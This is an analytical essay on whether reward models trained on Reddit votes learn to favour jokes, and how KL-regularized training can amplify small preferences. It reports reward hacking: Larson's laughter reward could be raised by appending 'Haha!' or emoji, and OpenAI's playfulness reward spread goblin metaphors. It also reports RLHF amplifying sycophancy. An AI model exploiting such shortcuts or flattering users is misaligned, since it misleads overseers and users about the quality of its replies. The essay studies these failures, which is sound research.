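SHP's creators trained a reward model on the dataset. The model card, Stanford NLP's *SteamSHP-Large*, describes a 780-million-parameter model that takes a post and two replies and outputs the letter of the reply it predicts people will find more helpful. Its training data also included the helpfulness pairs in HH-RLHF.

The creators used only 125,000 of the 392,000 available training examples. Following their own advice, they dropped examples that were too long and SHP pairs in which the preferred comment scored less than twice as high as the other. They also used at most five SHP pairs per post. They report that training on fewer pairs with a stronger signal worked better than training on all of them, but they give no figures for the comparison.

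The table shows how often SteamSHP picked the preferred comment in each subreddit's test pairs.

| Subreddit | Accuracy | Subreddit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| asksocialscience | 82.3% | askcarguys | 73.0% |
| legaladvice | 79.6% | asksciencefiction | 72.7% |
| askanthropology | 79.3% | askculinary | 72.0% |
| askphysics | 78.9% | askengineers | 71.5% |
| askvet | 77.0% | changemyview | 69.8% |
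| askhr | 75.1% | askscience | 69.3% |
| askhistorians | 74.8% | askdocs | 69.2% |
| askacademia | 74.4% | askphilosophy | 68.4% |
| explainlikeimfive | 73.1% | askbaking | 66.6% |

On HH-RLHF, SteamSHP was right 73.1% of the time. The model card gives an overall average of 72.0%, which is probably weighted by the number of test pairs, because the unweighted average of the 19 accuracies is 73.7%. These results leave out about a tenth of the test pairs, which were too long for the model.

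SteamSHP's accuracies don't show whether it gives jokes higher scores. It does about as well on AskScienceFiction, where playful answers are welcome, as on AskCulinary, but a model could reach 72% in either subreddit whether or not it scored humor higher.

Stanford NLP warns that the model doesn't measure which reply is less harmful and may reproduce misinformation and biases from its training data. The model card cites Anthropic's finding that models optimized for human preference can produce flattery at the expense of the truth, but it doesn't mention humor.

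The sample code in SteamSHP's model card includes a relevant example. A grocery service has delivered 50 pounds of limes instead of five, and the customer wants ideas for using them. One reply suggests freezing the juice and zest in small quantities. The other reads "Lime marmalade lol", and SteamSHP picks it. But marmalade is a real use for limes, so the choice may reflect the suggestion rather than the "lol". Rerunning the example without that word would help show whether it affected the result.

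### What the named features leave out

Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on their filtered Reddit pairs, using Meta's three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 language model as the base. The reward model's AUC was 0.833, higher than those of the reward models they trained on Chatbot Arena, Community Alignment, HH-RLHF and PRISM. Reddit votes were thus fairly predictable from the text, although keeping only wins by at least two to one must have helped.

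The interpretable features reached 0.717 on the same task. A linear model that used all 1,536 numbers in each reply's embedding reached 0.770, so nearly half of the gap between the features and the reward model comes from reducing the embeddings to a few features. The other 0.063 comes from something the reward model used and the linear model couldn't. This could include how well a reply fits the question, or the word order of a punchline, since a good joke and a botched version may have almost the same embedding.

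The reward model may therefore have learned a stronger preference for good jokes than the 3% suggests, with bad jokes pulling the average down, or it may have learned no such preference. Movva and colleagues used the model to measure how predictable the votes were and didn't examine which features raised its rewards.

### Longer or shorter?

The available evidence for SHP suggests that models trained on Reddit votes favor longer replies, although they might be expected to favor short ones if voters reward punchiness. This evidence comes from policies rather than separate reward models.

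Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, trained language models on SHP with direct preference optimization (DPO). The winning comments in their data averaged 529 in length when they won by a large margin and 462 when they won by a small one. The paper doesn't give the unit. After training, the smaller of their two models, Pythia 2.8B, wrote replies that averaged 765 in length. Without the model's average length before training, it is impossible to tell how much of that came from the votes.

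The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo compare each model's replies with those of the same model before preference training. On SHP questions, replies from the larger model, LLaMA 7B, won 42.1% of the time, but only 28.0% after an adjustment for length. This large drop suggests that training on SHP made the replies longer and that GPT-4 Turbo favored them for their length. For Pythia, the adjustment lowered the win rate only from 52.9% to 51.8%.

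Reward models trained on other data also tend to favor length. *A Long Way To Go* (2023) found a strong correlation between length and reward for a model trained on WebGPT, a set of comparisons between answers to questions. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) compared the rewards that ten common reward models gave to concise, ordinary and detailed answers by GPT-4. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average reward and the concise ones the lowest. The detailed answers also contained more information, so some of that preference may be reasonable. *One Bias After Another* (2026) still found length bias in tests of five recent reward models, including some of the best available.

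A reward model could reward wit and length separately, so this evidence doesn't show that reward models penalize jokes. A test for humor has to control for length.

### A direct test for humor

The simplest way to test whether a reward model has learned to prefer jokes is to compare its rewards for a plain answer, the same answer with a joke added, and a joke alone. The test also needs two controls. Adding a dull sentence to the plain answer shows how much of any gain comes from length, and a short serious reply shows how the joke alone compares with other short replies. The rewards in this table are invented.

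| Version | Reply to the person whose lunch keeps disappearing | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Plain advice | "Keep your lunch in an insulated bag at your desk." | 1.20 |
| Advice with a dull addition | The same, followed by "I hope that makes sense." | 1.25 |
| Advice with a joke added | The same, followed by "Sleep with one eye open." | 1.45 |
| Short serious reply | "Maybe talk to HR." | 0.40 |
| Joke alone | "Call the police. That's grand theft avocado." | 0.70 |

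This model has learned to reward wit. Adding the joke raises the score by 0.20 more than adding the dull sentence, so the model predicts that people would choose the funnier version 55% of the time. But it hasn't learned to score jokes above useful advice, because it predicts that the joke alone would beat the plain advice only 38% of the time. If jokes alone scored higher than plain advice across hundreds of serious questions, that would be good evidence that the model had learned to score amusement above information.

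One joke about an avocado isn't enough, so researchers would need several jokes for each question, and people to rate how funny each joke is and check that the advice is still complete. Including unfunny jokes would help show whether the model rewards humor or just casual language. Pairing some jokes with the wrong questions would show whether the model has DialogRPT's trouble with relevance. Training a second copy of the same starting model on annotators' choices would also help, since a language model may be biased for or against jokes before it is trained on votes.

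SteamSHP would be a convenient starting point because it is public and small. To score a single reply, developers compare it with an empty one and use the probability that SteamSHP assigns to the real reply. According to Stanford NLP, this probability is nearly always between 0.8 and 1, so different replies get similar scores. Researchers could use the log-odds instead, where 0.95 and 0.99 are much further apart, or have the model compare two versions directly.

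A search found no published test of this kind on a reward model trained on Reddit votes, though one may exist. ValueScope comes closest because its score predictors resemble reward models, but it tested only the effect of adding humor and did not add dull sentences as a control for length.

### Filters and vote counts

Without that test, developers can't know whether they need to correct a preference for jokes. They have several ways to change what a reward model learns from votes, but none of the studies behind these methods measured the effect on humor.

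The simplest option is a stricter vote filter, like the two-to-one rule for SteamSHP. This removes close contests, which a few stray votes could have decided, but it also discards data and doesn't target jokes. It would keep the lunch joke's win but drop a careful answer's win over a joke by 150 to 100. If jokes that catch on collect votes faster than anything else, the filter could even raise the share of jokes among the winners.

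Cho and colleagues keep the close contests but give them less influence. Ordinary training treats every win as certain. Their method, vote-based preference optimization (VPO), sets a target probability from the two scores:

$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

Here $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the scores of the two comments, and $c$ determines how cautiously the method treats small numbers of votes. With $c = 1$, as in their experiments, the lunch joke's target is $311/432$, or 0.72. A win by 121 to 120 has a target of 0.502, so it teaches the model almost nothing. Training then uses the target in place of certainty:

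$$L = -\hat{\theta}\log\sigma(\delta) - (1-\hat{\theta})\log\sigma(-\delta)$$

where $\delta$ is the winner's reward minus the loser's. For the lunch pair, the loss is lowest when the joke's reward is 0.94 higher. Under the ordinary loss there is no such limit, and the model can always lower its loss a little by widening the gap.

VPO, the vote-based version of DPO, helped LLaMA 7B considerably. Trained on SHP with ordinary DPO, the model did worse than before preference training, winning only 32.7% of comparisons on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. With VPO it won 55.4%. Pythia 2.8B improved from 55.9% to 57.1%, a gain smaller than the statistical error of about 1.5 points on each figure.

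The paper also contains one of the few remarks about entertaining replies in work on SHP. Cho and colleagues noticed that models trained with another method, identity preference optimization, often wrote less clear but more engaging replies. They speculate that this reflects Reddit, where such replies often get many upvotes. In their example, a user asks why shower water feels different on the head than on the body, and a short comment about the uneven distribution of nerves outscored a longer one about hair 21 to 9. This is weak support for the idea, because the short comment isn't a joke and nerves may well be part of the answer.

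VPO would reduce the influence of jokes that win narrowly, but not of jokes that win by a wide margin. If a joke outscores good advice 6,000 to 20, its target probability is 0.997. The formula also treats scores as if each voter had independently chosen between the two comments, so a joke that reached the top of the page by luck would look like a clear favorite.

### Telling the model which community voted

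A joke that suits r/humor may be out of place in r/legaladvice, so another approach is to include the subreddit's name in the model's input. In *COMPO*, Kumar, Park and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of nearly 1.4 million training pairs from 187 subreddits and trained reward models with and without the subreddit's name in front of each question.

| Subject of the subreddits | Accuracy without the name | Accuracy with the name |
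|---|---|---|
| Science | 66.1% | 66.2% |
| History | 64.1% | 65.2% |
| Finance | 65.7% | 66.0% |
| Gender and sexuality | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Politics | 63.4% | 64.2% |

The subreddit's name added between 0.1 and 1.2 points. Many posts probably reveal their subreddit anyway, since someone who asks about string theory is unlikely to be writing in a finance forum. In a later analysis, Kumar and colleagues found that the name helped less when a classifier could guess the subreddit from the post.

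The effect on language models trained with DPO was larger. People recruited to judge replies for eight subreddits were asked which reply would get more upvotes there. They chose the model given the subreddit as context 46.5% of the time and the ordinary model 37.1%, with the rest ties. They weren't asked which reply was more helpful, so a model that writes better snark would do well on this test if the community upvotes snark.

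In principle, a developer could train on every community and then request replies in the style of r/AskHistorians, where jokes are rare. But most questions to an assistant don't come from a subreddit, so the developer would have to choose a community for each one. Kumar and colleagues also warn that models fitted to one community could reproduce its stereotypes and create echo chambers.

The dataset isn't ideal for studying jokes because, to limit differences in length, it excludes pairs in which one reply has more than five times as many sentences as the other. It therefore leaves out any pair in which a one-sentence joke beat a six-sentence answer, and such pairs would be some of the best evidence of whether voters choose jokes over detailed help.

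### Relabelling and mixing

Developers can also change labels they consider wrong. Movva and colleagues tried this on Chatbot Arena data with a feature that represents refusing a request. The feature was strongest in pairs where one reply refused a toxic request and the other carried it out. Voters nearly always chose the reply that complied, so a reward model trained on their votes would learn to reward unsafe replies.

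The researchers swapped the winner and loser in a small part of the data, up to 1,000 of the pairs where the feature was strongest. On the safety questions of a benchmark called RewardBench 2, where guessing would be right 25% of the time, 1,000 swaps raised the reward model's accuracy from 8.9% to 46.2%. Accuracy on the other parts of the benchmark, such as math and following instructions, didn't change significantly.

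The same procedure would do little about jokes. It worked for refusals because the votes were so one-sided. If jokes win 515 of 1,000 pairs, swapping every label would only reduce their wins to 485. Swapping only the pairs that jokes won would leave them with no wins, and the model would learn to penalize even harmless humor. To do better, people would have to read the pairs and swap only those where a joke beat an answer that the person needed. That would take time, and the readers would sometimes disagree.

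The last option is to mix Reddit votes with a dataset such as HH-RLHF, whose annotators have the opposite preference about jokes, so that the two preferences might cancel out. If jokes won 55% of 1,000 Reddit pairs and 45% of 1,000 annotated pairs, they would win half overall, and the best $\delta$ would be zero.

The opposing preferences may not cancel out. Reddit posts and conversations with an assistant look very different, and a model that can tell them apart could learn to reward jokes in one setting and penalize them in the other. That might be a good result for an assistant, unless a user writes like a Redditor. SteamSHP was trained on such a mixture, but its accuracy on the two sources doesn't show whether the preferences canceled out. Movva and colleagues warn that mixing datasets with conflicting preferences can affect models in unexpected ways.

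Annotated data also costs money to collect and has its own faults. In HH-RLHF, replies that express uncertainty or deflect instead of answering directly have a win-rate change of −14%. A developer who adds this data to make a model less flippant may also make it overconfident.

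## What happens to a language model trained on that reward

A reward model's slight preference for jokes can become a strong habit in the language model trained on its rewards, or it can disappear. The outcome depends on how hard the training pushes toward high rewards and what else the reward model scores highly.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

In reinforcement learning, the language model generates replies to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more probable. The cycle then repeats with new replies. Because the language model is trained on its own replies, it can drift toward replies unlike anything Reddit readers voted on, and the reward model's scores for those may be very unreliable.

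Developers usually limit this drift by subtracting a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With $\pi$ for the policy, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the model before training and $r$ for the reward, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The first part is the average reward. The sum in the second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the starting model answers the lunch question with the line about grand theft avocado 1% of the time, and the trained policy does so 10% of the time. Each use of the line contributes $\log 10$, or about 2.3, to the average that makes up the divergence. At $\beta = 0.1$, the penalty for each use is 0.23 points of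 reward.

The best possible policy has a simple formula, and *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short proof. At the optimum, moving a little probability from one reply to another can't improve the total, so every reply must satisfy

$$r(x,y) - \beta\left(\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0$$

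Here $\lambda$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Training therefore multiplies each reply's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. Two replies with the same reward keep their relative odds, and a reply that the starting model would never write still has zero probability. Direct preference optimization (DPO) is designed to reach the same optimum.

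### How far a small preference can grow

The estimated three-point win-rate change for jokes on Reddit corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.06. If every joke receives 0.06 more reward than every reply without a joke, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a joke by $e^{0.06/\beta}$. The table shows the result for a starting model that jokes in 5% of its replies.

| Penalty strength β | Odds of a joke multiplied by | Share of replies that are jokes |
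|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.1 | 5.6% |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 9% |
| 0.05 | 3.3 | 15% |
| 0.01 | 403 | 96% |

With the weakest penalty, the policy jokes almost all the time, even though voters barely preferred jokes. The general reason is that linear differences in reward become exponential differences in probability (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*). Values of $\beta$ aren't comparable between projects, because doubling all the rewards has the same effect as halving $\beta$.

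The table assumes that training reaches the optimum, that the gap is the same for every joke, and that the reward model rewards no other trait. The last assumption is the least realistic, because by the same estimates concise, direct advice has a reward gap of 0.64. Suppose the starting model writes 5% jokes (reward 0.06), 20% concise advice (0.64) and 75% ordinary replies (0). At $\beta = 0.1$, advice grows to 99% of replies and jokes fall below 0.1%, even though jokes still earn a higher reward than ordinary replies. But some replies are both jokes and concise advice, such as "Label the box 'Kevin's biopsy'", and a policy might learn to write more of those.

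The gap also varies from joke to joke. Suppose half the jokes are good and earn 1 point, half fall flat and earn −1, and every serious reply earns 0.1. The average joke earns less than a serious reply, and with a very strong penalty ($\beta = 10$) jokes become slightly rarer. But at $\beta = 0.5$ they rise from 5% to 14% of replies, and at $\beta = 0.1$ to more than 99%, nearly all of them good. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove more generally that a trait becomes more common when the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ is higher for replies with it than for replies without it. Under weak penalties, a few very high rewards can dominate that average.

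Shapira and colleagues studied sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, but their proof applies to any trait. They also tested the idea on real reward models. For each question in which a user suggested a wrong answer, they collected 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, the agreeing replies had a higher average reward. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more replies led to more agreement on the questions where agreement had the higher average reward, and to less agreement on the others. Nobody has published the same test for jokes.

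Their work also suggests a remedy that doesn't require changing the votes. Developers can subtract just enough reward from replies with the trait to keep it from becoming more common. In the simple case above, subtracting 0.06 from every joke would hold jokes at 5%. This requires a program that reliably detects jokes, and as Shapira and colleagues warn about their own detector of agreement, training might exploit its mistakes. The model could learn to write jokes that the detector misses.

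A weak penalty can also make a policy's jokes repetitive. If two jokes start out equally likely and earn rewards of 1.0 and 0.9, the better one becomes about three times as likely as the other at $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.01$, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely, so the policy would tell it over and over. An early version of ChatGPT also repeated its jokes, though not necessarily for this reason. In a 2023 study by Jentzsch and Kersting, more than 90% of the 1,008 jokes it produced were repeats of the same 25.

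### KARMA, a policy trained on Reddit votes

In *KARMA*, Scott and Roberts (2026) ran the most direct experiment on training a policy with a reward from Reddit scores. They wanted language models to get better at "reading the room", which includes knowing when a joke is appropriate. They used about 80,000 posts and 400,000 comments from 14,000 subreddits.

They used a yes-or-no label instead of pairs. A comment counts as "rewarding" if its score is at least 40% of its parent's score, so a reply to the 310-point joke about Kevin's biopsy would need 124 points. The rule is meant to adjust for community size, but it works badly at low scores. Every comment starts with one point, so a reply that nobody votes on counts as rewarding if its parent has two points. Unlike SHP's timing rule, the label also doesn't correct for early posting.

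Scott and Roberts trained a reward model with about a billion parameters to predict this label from the post, the parent comment, some competing replies and the comment itself. It was right 70.8% of the time on comments outside its training data. The one example they print of a rewarding comment is punchy but isn't a joke. It comes from a thread about why people have stopped being curious: "AI didn't kill curiosity, it just made distraction way easier than learning."

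They then trained six language models, from 70 million to 8 billion parameters, with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method. They trained each model in two separate runs, one on prompts from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary chatbot conversations, and one on Reddit conversations. Both runs used the same reward model, so comparing them separates the effect of the reward from the effect of exposure to Reddit's language.

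The reward was the predicted probability that a reply is "rewarding", so the rewards of any two replies could differ by at most 1. The penalty strength was 0.5, and if the penalty worked as in the formula above, training could multiply the odds of one reply relative to another by at most $e^{1/0.5}$, or about 7.4. If the reward model rated jokes 10 percentage points more likely to be rewarding than other replies, their share at the optimum would rise only from 5% to 6%. So even a reward that clearly favored jokes might have had little visible effect.

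The table shows the results for humor and truthfulness. Higher is better on both tests.

| Model | Humor, before | Humor, chat data | Humor, Reddit data | TruthfulQA, before | TruthfulQA, chat data | TruthfulQA, Reddit data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.498 | 0.514 | 0.527 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.535 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.509 | 0.512 | 0.516 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
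| Pythia 70M | 0.489 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.501 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.499 | 0.510 | 0.515 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

#### Did the models become funnier?

Scores rose in all 12 cases, and Scott and Roberts conclude that training improved humor in all six models. They describe the benchmark as covering both recognizing and generating humor. But *ColBERT* (Annamoradnejad and Zoghi, 2020), which introduced the benchmark, describes the task as only telling jokes from other texts, so the scores don't measure whether a model writes anything funny. The benchmark contains 100,000 short jokes, mostly from Reddit's joke forums, and 100,000 Huffington Post headlines.

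Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, and the six models were still close to that after training. The best model in the table scores 0.535, while the creators' own classifier reached 0.982 and a simple one that only counted words reached 0.876. A model that always gives the same answer also scores exactly 0.5, so Pythia 70M's rise from 0.489 to 0.500 may mean only that it stopped varying its answers. Pythia 1B gained 0.001, which is about the size of the statistical error even if the test used all 200,000 texts.

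The gains were at least as large with Reddit data as with chat data in every model. But the benchmark's jokes come from Reddit and its headlines don't, so some of the difference could reflect familiarity with how Redditors write. To find out whether the models became funnier, the researchers would have needed people to compare replies from before and after training and, ideally, check whether the answers were still complete.

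A companion paper by the same authors, *Reward-Guided Fine-Tuning of Language Models with Social Feedback* (2026), reports "improved humor and engagement" in its abstract. But *KARMA* describes that paper as having no empirical evaluation, so the companion paper adds little support.

#### Did they become less truthful?

TruthfulQA consists of questions that many people answer with a popular misconception. *KARMA*'s abstract states that factuality was "consistently diminished" in all conditions, including when the policy never saw Reddit data. The table supports this for the chat data, where all six scores fell, but with Reddit data the scores fell for the two Falcon models and LLaMA and rose for all three Pythia models.

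Two of those increases look suspicious. Pythia 1B is about 14 times as large as Pythia 70M and started with a much lower score, yet after training on Reddit data they scored −5.436 and −5.435. They also have identical scores on the paper's tests of bias and sycophancy. Perhaps both models had broken down and responded to everything in much the same way, or perhaps the tables contain an error. Either way, the two increases are poor evidence that Reddit data makes a model more truthful.

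Scott and Roberts don't define the scale, so the size of these changes is hard to judge. If the scale measures the log-probability of a true answer, a score could fall because the model's style has changed, even if the model is no more likely to assert a falsehood.

Scott and Roberts ran MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, to check whether training had made the models forget things. Every score fell, but by no more than 0.03, which they take as a sign that forgetting doesn't explain the TruthfulQA results. That is reasonable for the Falcon and LLaMA models, which started between 0.39 and 0.65. The Pythia models started between 0.20 and 0.25, no better than the 0.25 expected from guessing among four options, so they had no measurable knowledge to lose.

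The results don't indicate that wit caused the drop in TruthfulQA scores. With chat data, Pythia 1B had the largest drop and the smallest gain on the humor test, while Pythia 70M had the smallest drop and a larger humor gain. This comparison can't rule wit out, though, because the humor test doesn't measure joking.

Five of the six models became less sycophantic with chat data, so sycophancy seems an unlikely cause of the lower TruthfulQA scores. Voters may reward confident claims whether or not they are true, or this kind of training may lower TruthfulQA scores whatever the reward. *KARMA* has no control to help separate these explanations, such as a second copy of each model trained on a reward unrelated to Reddit until it has drifted equally far from the original.

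Training for a different audience's approval also had mixed effects on truthfulness. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two models write social media posts about news articles, and 20 simulated users chose between pairs of posts. They then trained each model on its winning posts. Disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.0% of posts for Qwen but fell from 7.8% to 6.6% for Llama. When they also trained the models to predict the users' comments, the rates were 4.8% for Qwen and 5.5% for Llama. The abstract mentions only the increase. The study used no Reddit votes and didn't measure humor.

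#### Toxicity as a clue about snark

*KARMA* measures toxicity, which includes insults and threats, but it does not measure snark. With chat data, toxicity fell in five of the six models and barely changed in LLaMA. With Reddit data, it fell in the three Pythia models but rose in both Falcon models and in LLaMA, where it went from 0.069 to 0.093.

The reward alone therefore doesn't seem to have taught the models to be abusive. They became more toxic only when they also practiced on Reddit conversations, and even then only half of them did. But snark isn't always toxic, and a toxicity filter probably wouldn't flag a comment like "Imagine needing the internet to solve a sandwich."

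#### A better predictor that made a worse teacher

Scott and Roberts also trained a version of the reward model that received the subreddit's name and the time of posting. It predicted the labels with 3% to 4% higher accuracy, and the AUC rose from 0.750 to 0.772. They used this version to train two of the language models again.

Falcon 1B scored worse than before any training on three of the four reported tests. Its humor score fell from 0.498 to 0.491, its toxicity rose from 0.058 to 0.100, and its sycophancy rose from 0.482 to 0.593. All three had improved with the original reward model. The results for Pythia 1B were less clear. Its humor and bias scores were worse than with the original reward model, but its sycophancy score was slightly better. Its reported toxicity is −0.018, which would be impossible for a rate or a probability.

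Scott and Roberts suggest that the second reward model learned a shortcut. If comments posted in the morning or in certain subreddits usually do well, the model can predict votes from the time and subreddit and rely less on the text. The policy controls only the text, so it gets less useful guidance. The original comparison used ordinary chat prompts, which have no subreddit. If the new version did too, the reward model would have lacked information it had learned to rely on.

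Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-4 which reply would get more upvotes in a given community. Even without the subreddit's name, the policies trained on votes won 55% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the subject, against models that had only learned to imitate the winning comments. Naming the right subreddit helped further. Replies written for a random subreddit won only 41% to 48% of the time against those written for the right one.

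The two results are compatible because the studies had different goals. Kumar and colleagues judged replies by their expected popularity in a particular subreddit, so knowing the subreddit was useful. Scott and Roberts used general tests unrelated to any subreddit. But the models in the earlier study didn't write very well. Annotators flagged about 14% of replies from the model given the subreddit, and 19% from the ordinary model, as gibberish or repetitive.

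### Rewarding laughter directly

Two other cases from 2026 show what can happen when developers deliberately reward humor or playfulness. Neither used Reddit votes, but a reward based on those votes could have the same problems.

Larson (2026), in *Comedic Fool's Gold*, tried to train a 30-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, to be good-humored in ordinary conversation. In each session, the model being trained works with a partner model on an office task such as sorting a supply closet. Its instructions don't ask it to be funny. The partner sometimes jokes, complains or teases. The humor reward depends on how likely a third model, acting as the audience, is to begin its next message with laughter.

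Before relying on this reward, Larson tested whether a reply could earn it without being funny. Adding "Haha!" to the end of a reply raised the log-probability of laughter by 6.36 on average, which multiplies the typical probability by about 580. Adding a laughing emoji raised it nearly as much. Adding "Okay." had almost no effect, so the extra length alone did not cause the increase.

The policy's reward also rose if the partner had already laughed, because the audience model was then more likely to predict more laughter, whatever the policy wrote next. In the lunch thread, this would be like giving the advice about an insulated bag a higher humor score because someone had just written "lol" about the avocado.

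Larson also tried a reward for surprise, intended to favor replies that break an expectation but still make sense. It used embeddings to compare each reply with a predicted ordinary continuation and a predicted twist, and accepted replies that were closer to the twist. It accepted 12 of 50 witty replies and 13 of 50 replies with their words randomly shuffled.

| Shortcut | Countermeasure | Result |
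|---|---|---|
| Adding "Haha!", "lol" or certain emoji | Remove laughter from the audience model's copy of the text | The advantage fell to nearly zero for the expressions on the list |
| Adding "xD" or three other emoji | The same | These weren't on the list and kept most of their advantage |
| Adding "(laughs)" | The same | The advantage fell from 7.11 to 2.06 |
| Benefiting from the partner's laughter | Remove laughter from both speakers' text | This blocked the expressions on the list, while cleaning only the policy's text did not |
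| Shuffling the words | Require fluent language | The filter caught every shuffled reply, but the combined reward also rejected some witty ones and failed other checks |

Larson kept the laughter filter and dropped the surprise reward. The policy didn't learn these shortcuts, and even the expressions missing from the filter's list remained rare in its replies. Larson's tests show only that the shortcuts were available, and a policy might learn them in another training run.

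Similar tests would be useful for a reward model trained on Reddit votes. "Lol" might not be a shortcut to a high score there, because it tended to appear in low-scoring replies in DialogRPT's data, but some other phrase might be. *KARMA*'s reward model also takes the parent comment and competing replies as input, so someone else's joke could affect the score of a serious answer.

#### Training improved everything except the humor

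Larson trained the policy in three runs, each continuing from the last. The reward also included staying on topic, not repeating earlier replies and avoiding certain formatting errors. Larson set targets in advance for the humor score in the second and third runs.

In the first run, the combined score improved, but the humor score hardly changed. About two-thirds of the improvement came from fewer conversations that scored zero. In the second run, Larson raised the weight on humor from 0.3 to 0.6, and the humor score rose by only 0.0032. When Larson rescored the same conversations with the new laughter filter, the gain shrank to 0.0001.

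The third run used the filter during training and let training change more of the model. Humor rose by 0.0092, short of the 0.015 target. Two repeats of the evaluation with new conversations gave increases of 0.0148 and 0.0086, also below the target. The number of conversations with a score of zero fell from 184 to 110 out of 1,000.

A gain of 0.0092 on Larson's scale means that the audience model's typical probability for laughter rose by about 18%. Before the filter, adding "Haha!" raised the score by about 0.35 on the same scale. Training on the unfiltered version would have been risky because adding "Haha!" was a much easier way to increase the reward than writing something funnier.

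The exponential formula describes the policy that training would reach with unlimited time and a model capable of anything. Actual training is short (200 steps per run here) and improves whatever is easiest to improve. Staying on topic is easier to learn than being funny, so a policy trained on Reddit votes might pick up a casual tone or a preference for one-liners long before it learned to write good jokes.

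Nobody measured whether people found the trained model funnier. Larson also tested a scorer trained on people's ratings of cartoon captions, but it tended to rank things in the opposite order from the audience model. Neither is an established measure of conversational humor. Larson's results come from one family of models, so another model might learn more.

### How goblins spread through ChatGPT

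In the other case, a reward for playfulness had a large unintended effect. OpenAI reports in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI didn't consider this alarming at first, but the habit became more noticeable with GPT-5.4.

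ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and avoid taking things too seriously. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of goblins. It mentioned them nearly 80 times as often per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

The instructions didn't ask for goblins, but the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to favor them. When OpenAI compared replies to the same tasks with and without the creature words, the replies with them scored higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. A goblin metaphor may have been a reasonable sign of playfulness in a few replies, but training turned it into a habit, much as a small gap in the earlier example turned a few jokes into many.

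The habit also spread to replies where playfulness was not rewarded. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, yet during training, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without them. The simple formula misses this effect because it treats each prompt separately. The same parameters produce every reply, so training on one kind of prompt can change replies to others. A policy could therefore start joking in serious conversations even if the reward model favored jokes only in lighthearted ones.

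OpenAI also describes a way for the habit to reinforce itself. Developers sometimes reuse a model's replies as examples for later training. If those replies contain goblins, the next model learns to write about goblins by imitation, without needing the reward. When OpenAI searched the examples used for GPT-5.5, it found many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

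This is a company's account of its own investigation, and it gives percentage increases without the underlying rates, so the 175% increase could be from very rare to slightly less rare. The explanation is still convincing because three kinds of evidence support it: the concentration in one personality, the higher rewards and the parallel rise during training. But the post doesn't report whether the goblins made answers less useful.

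OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored the creatures and filtered them out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to keep them out.
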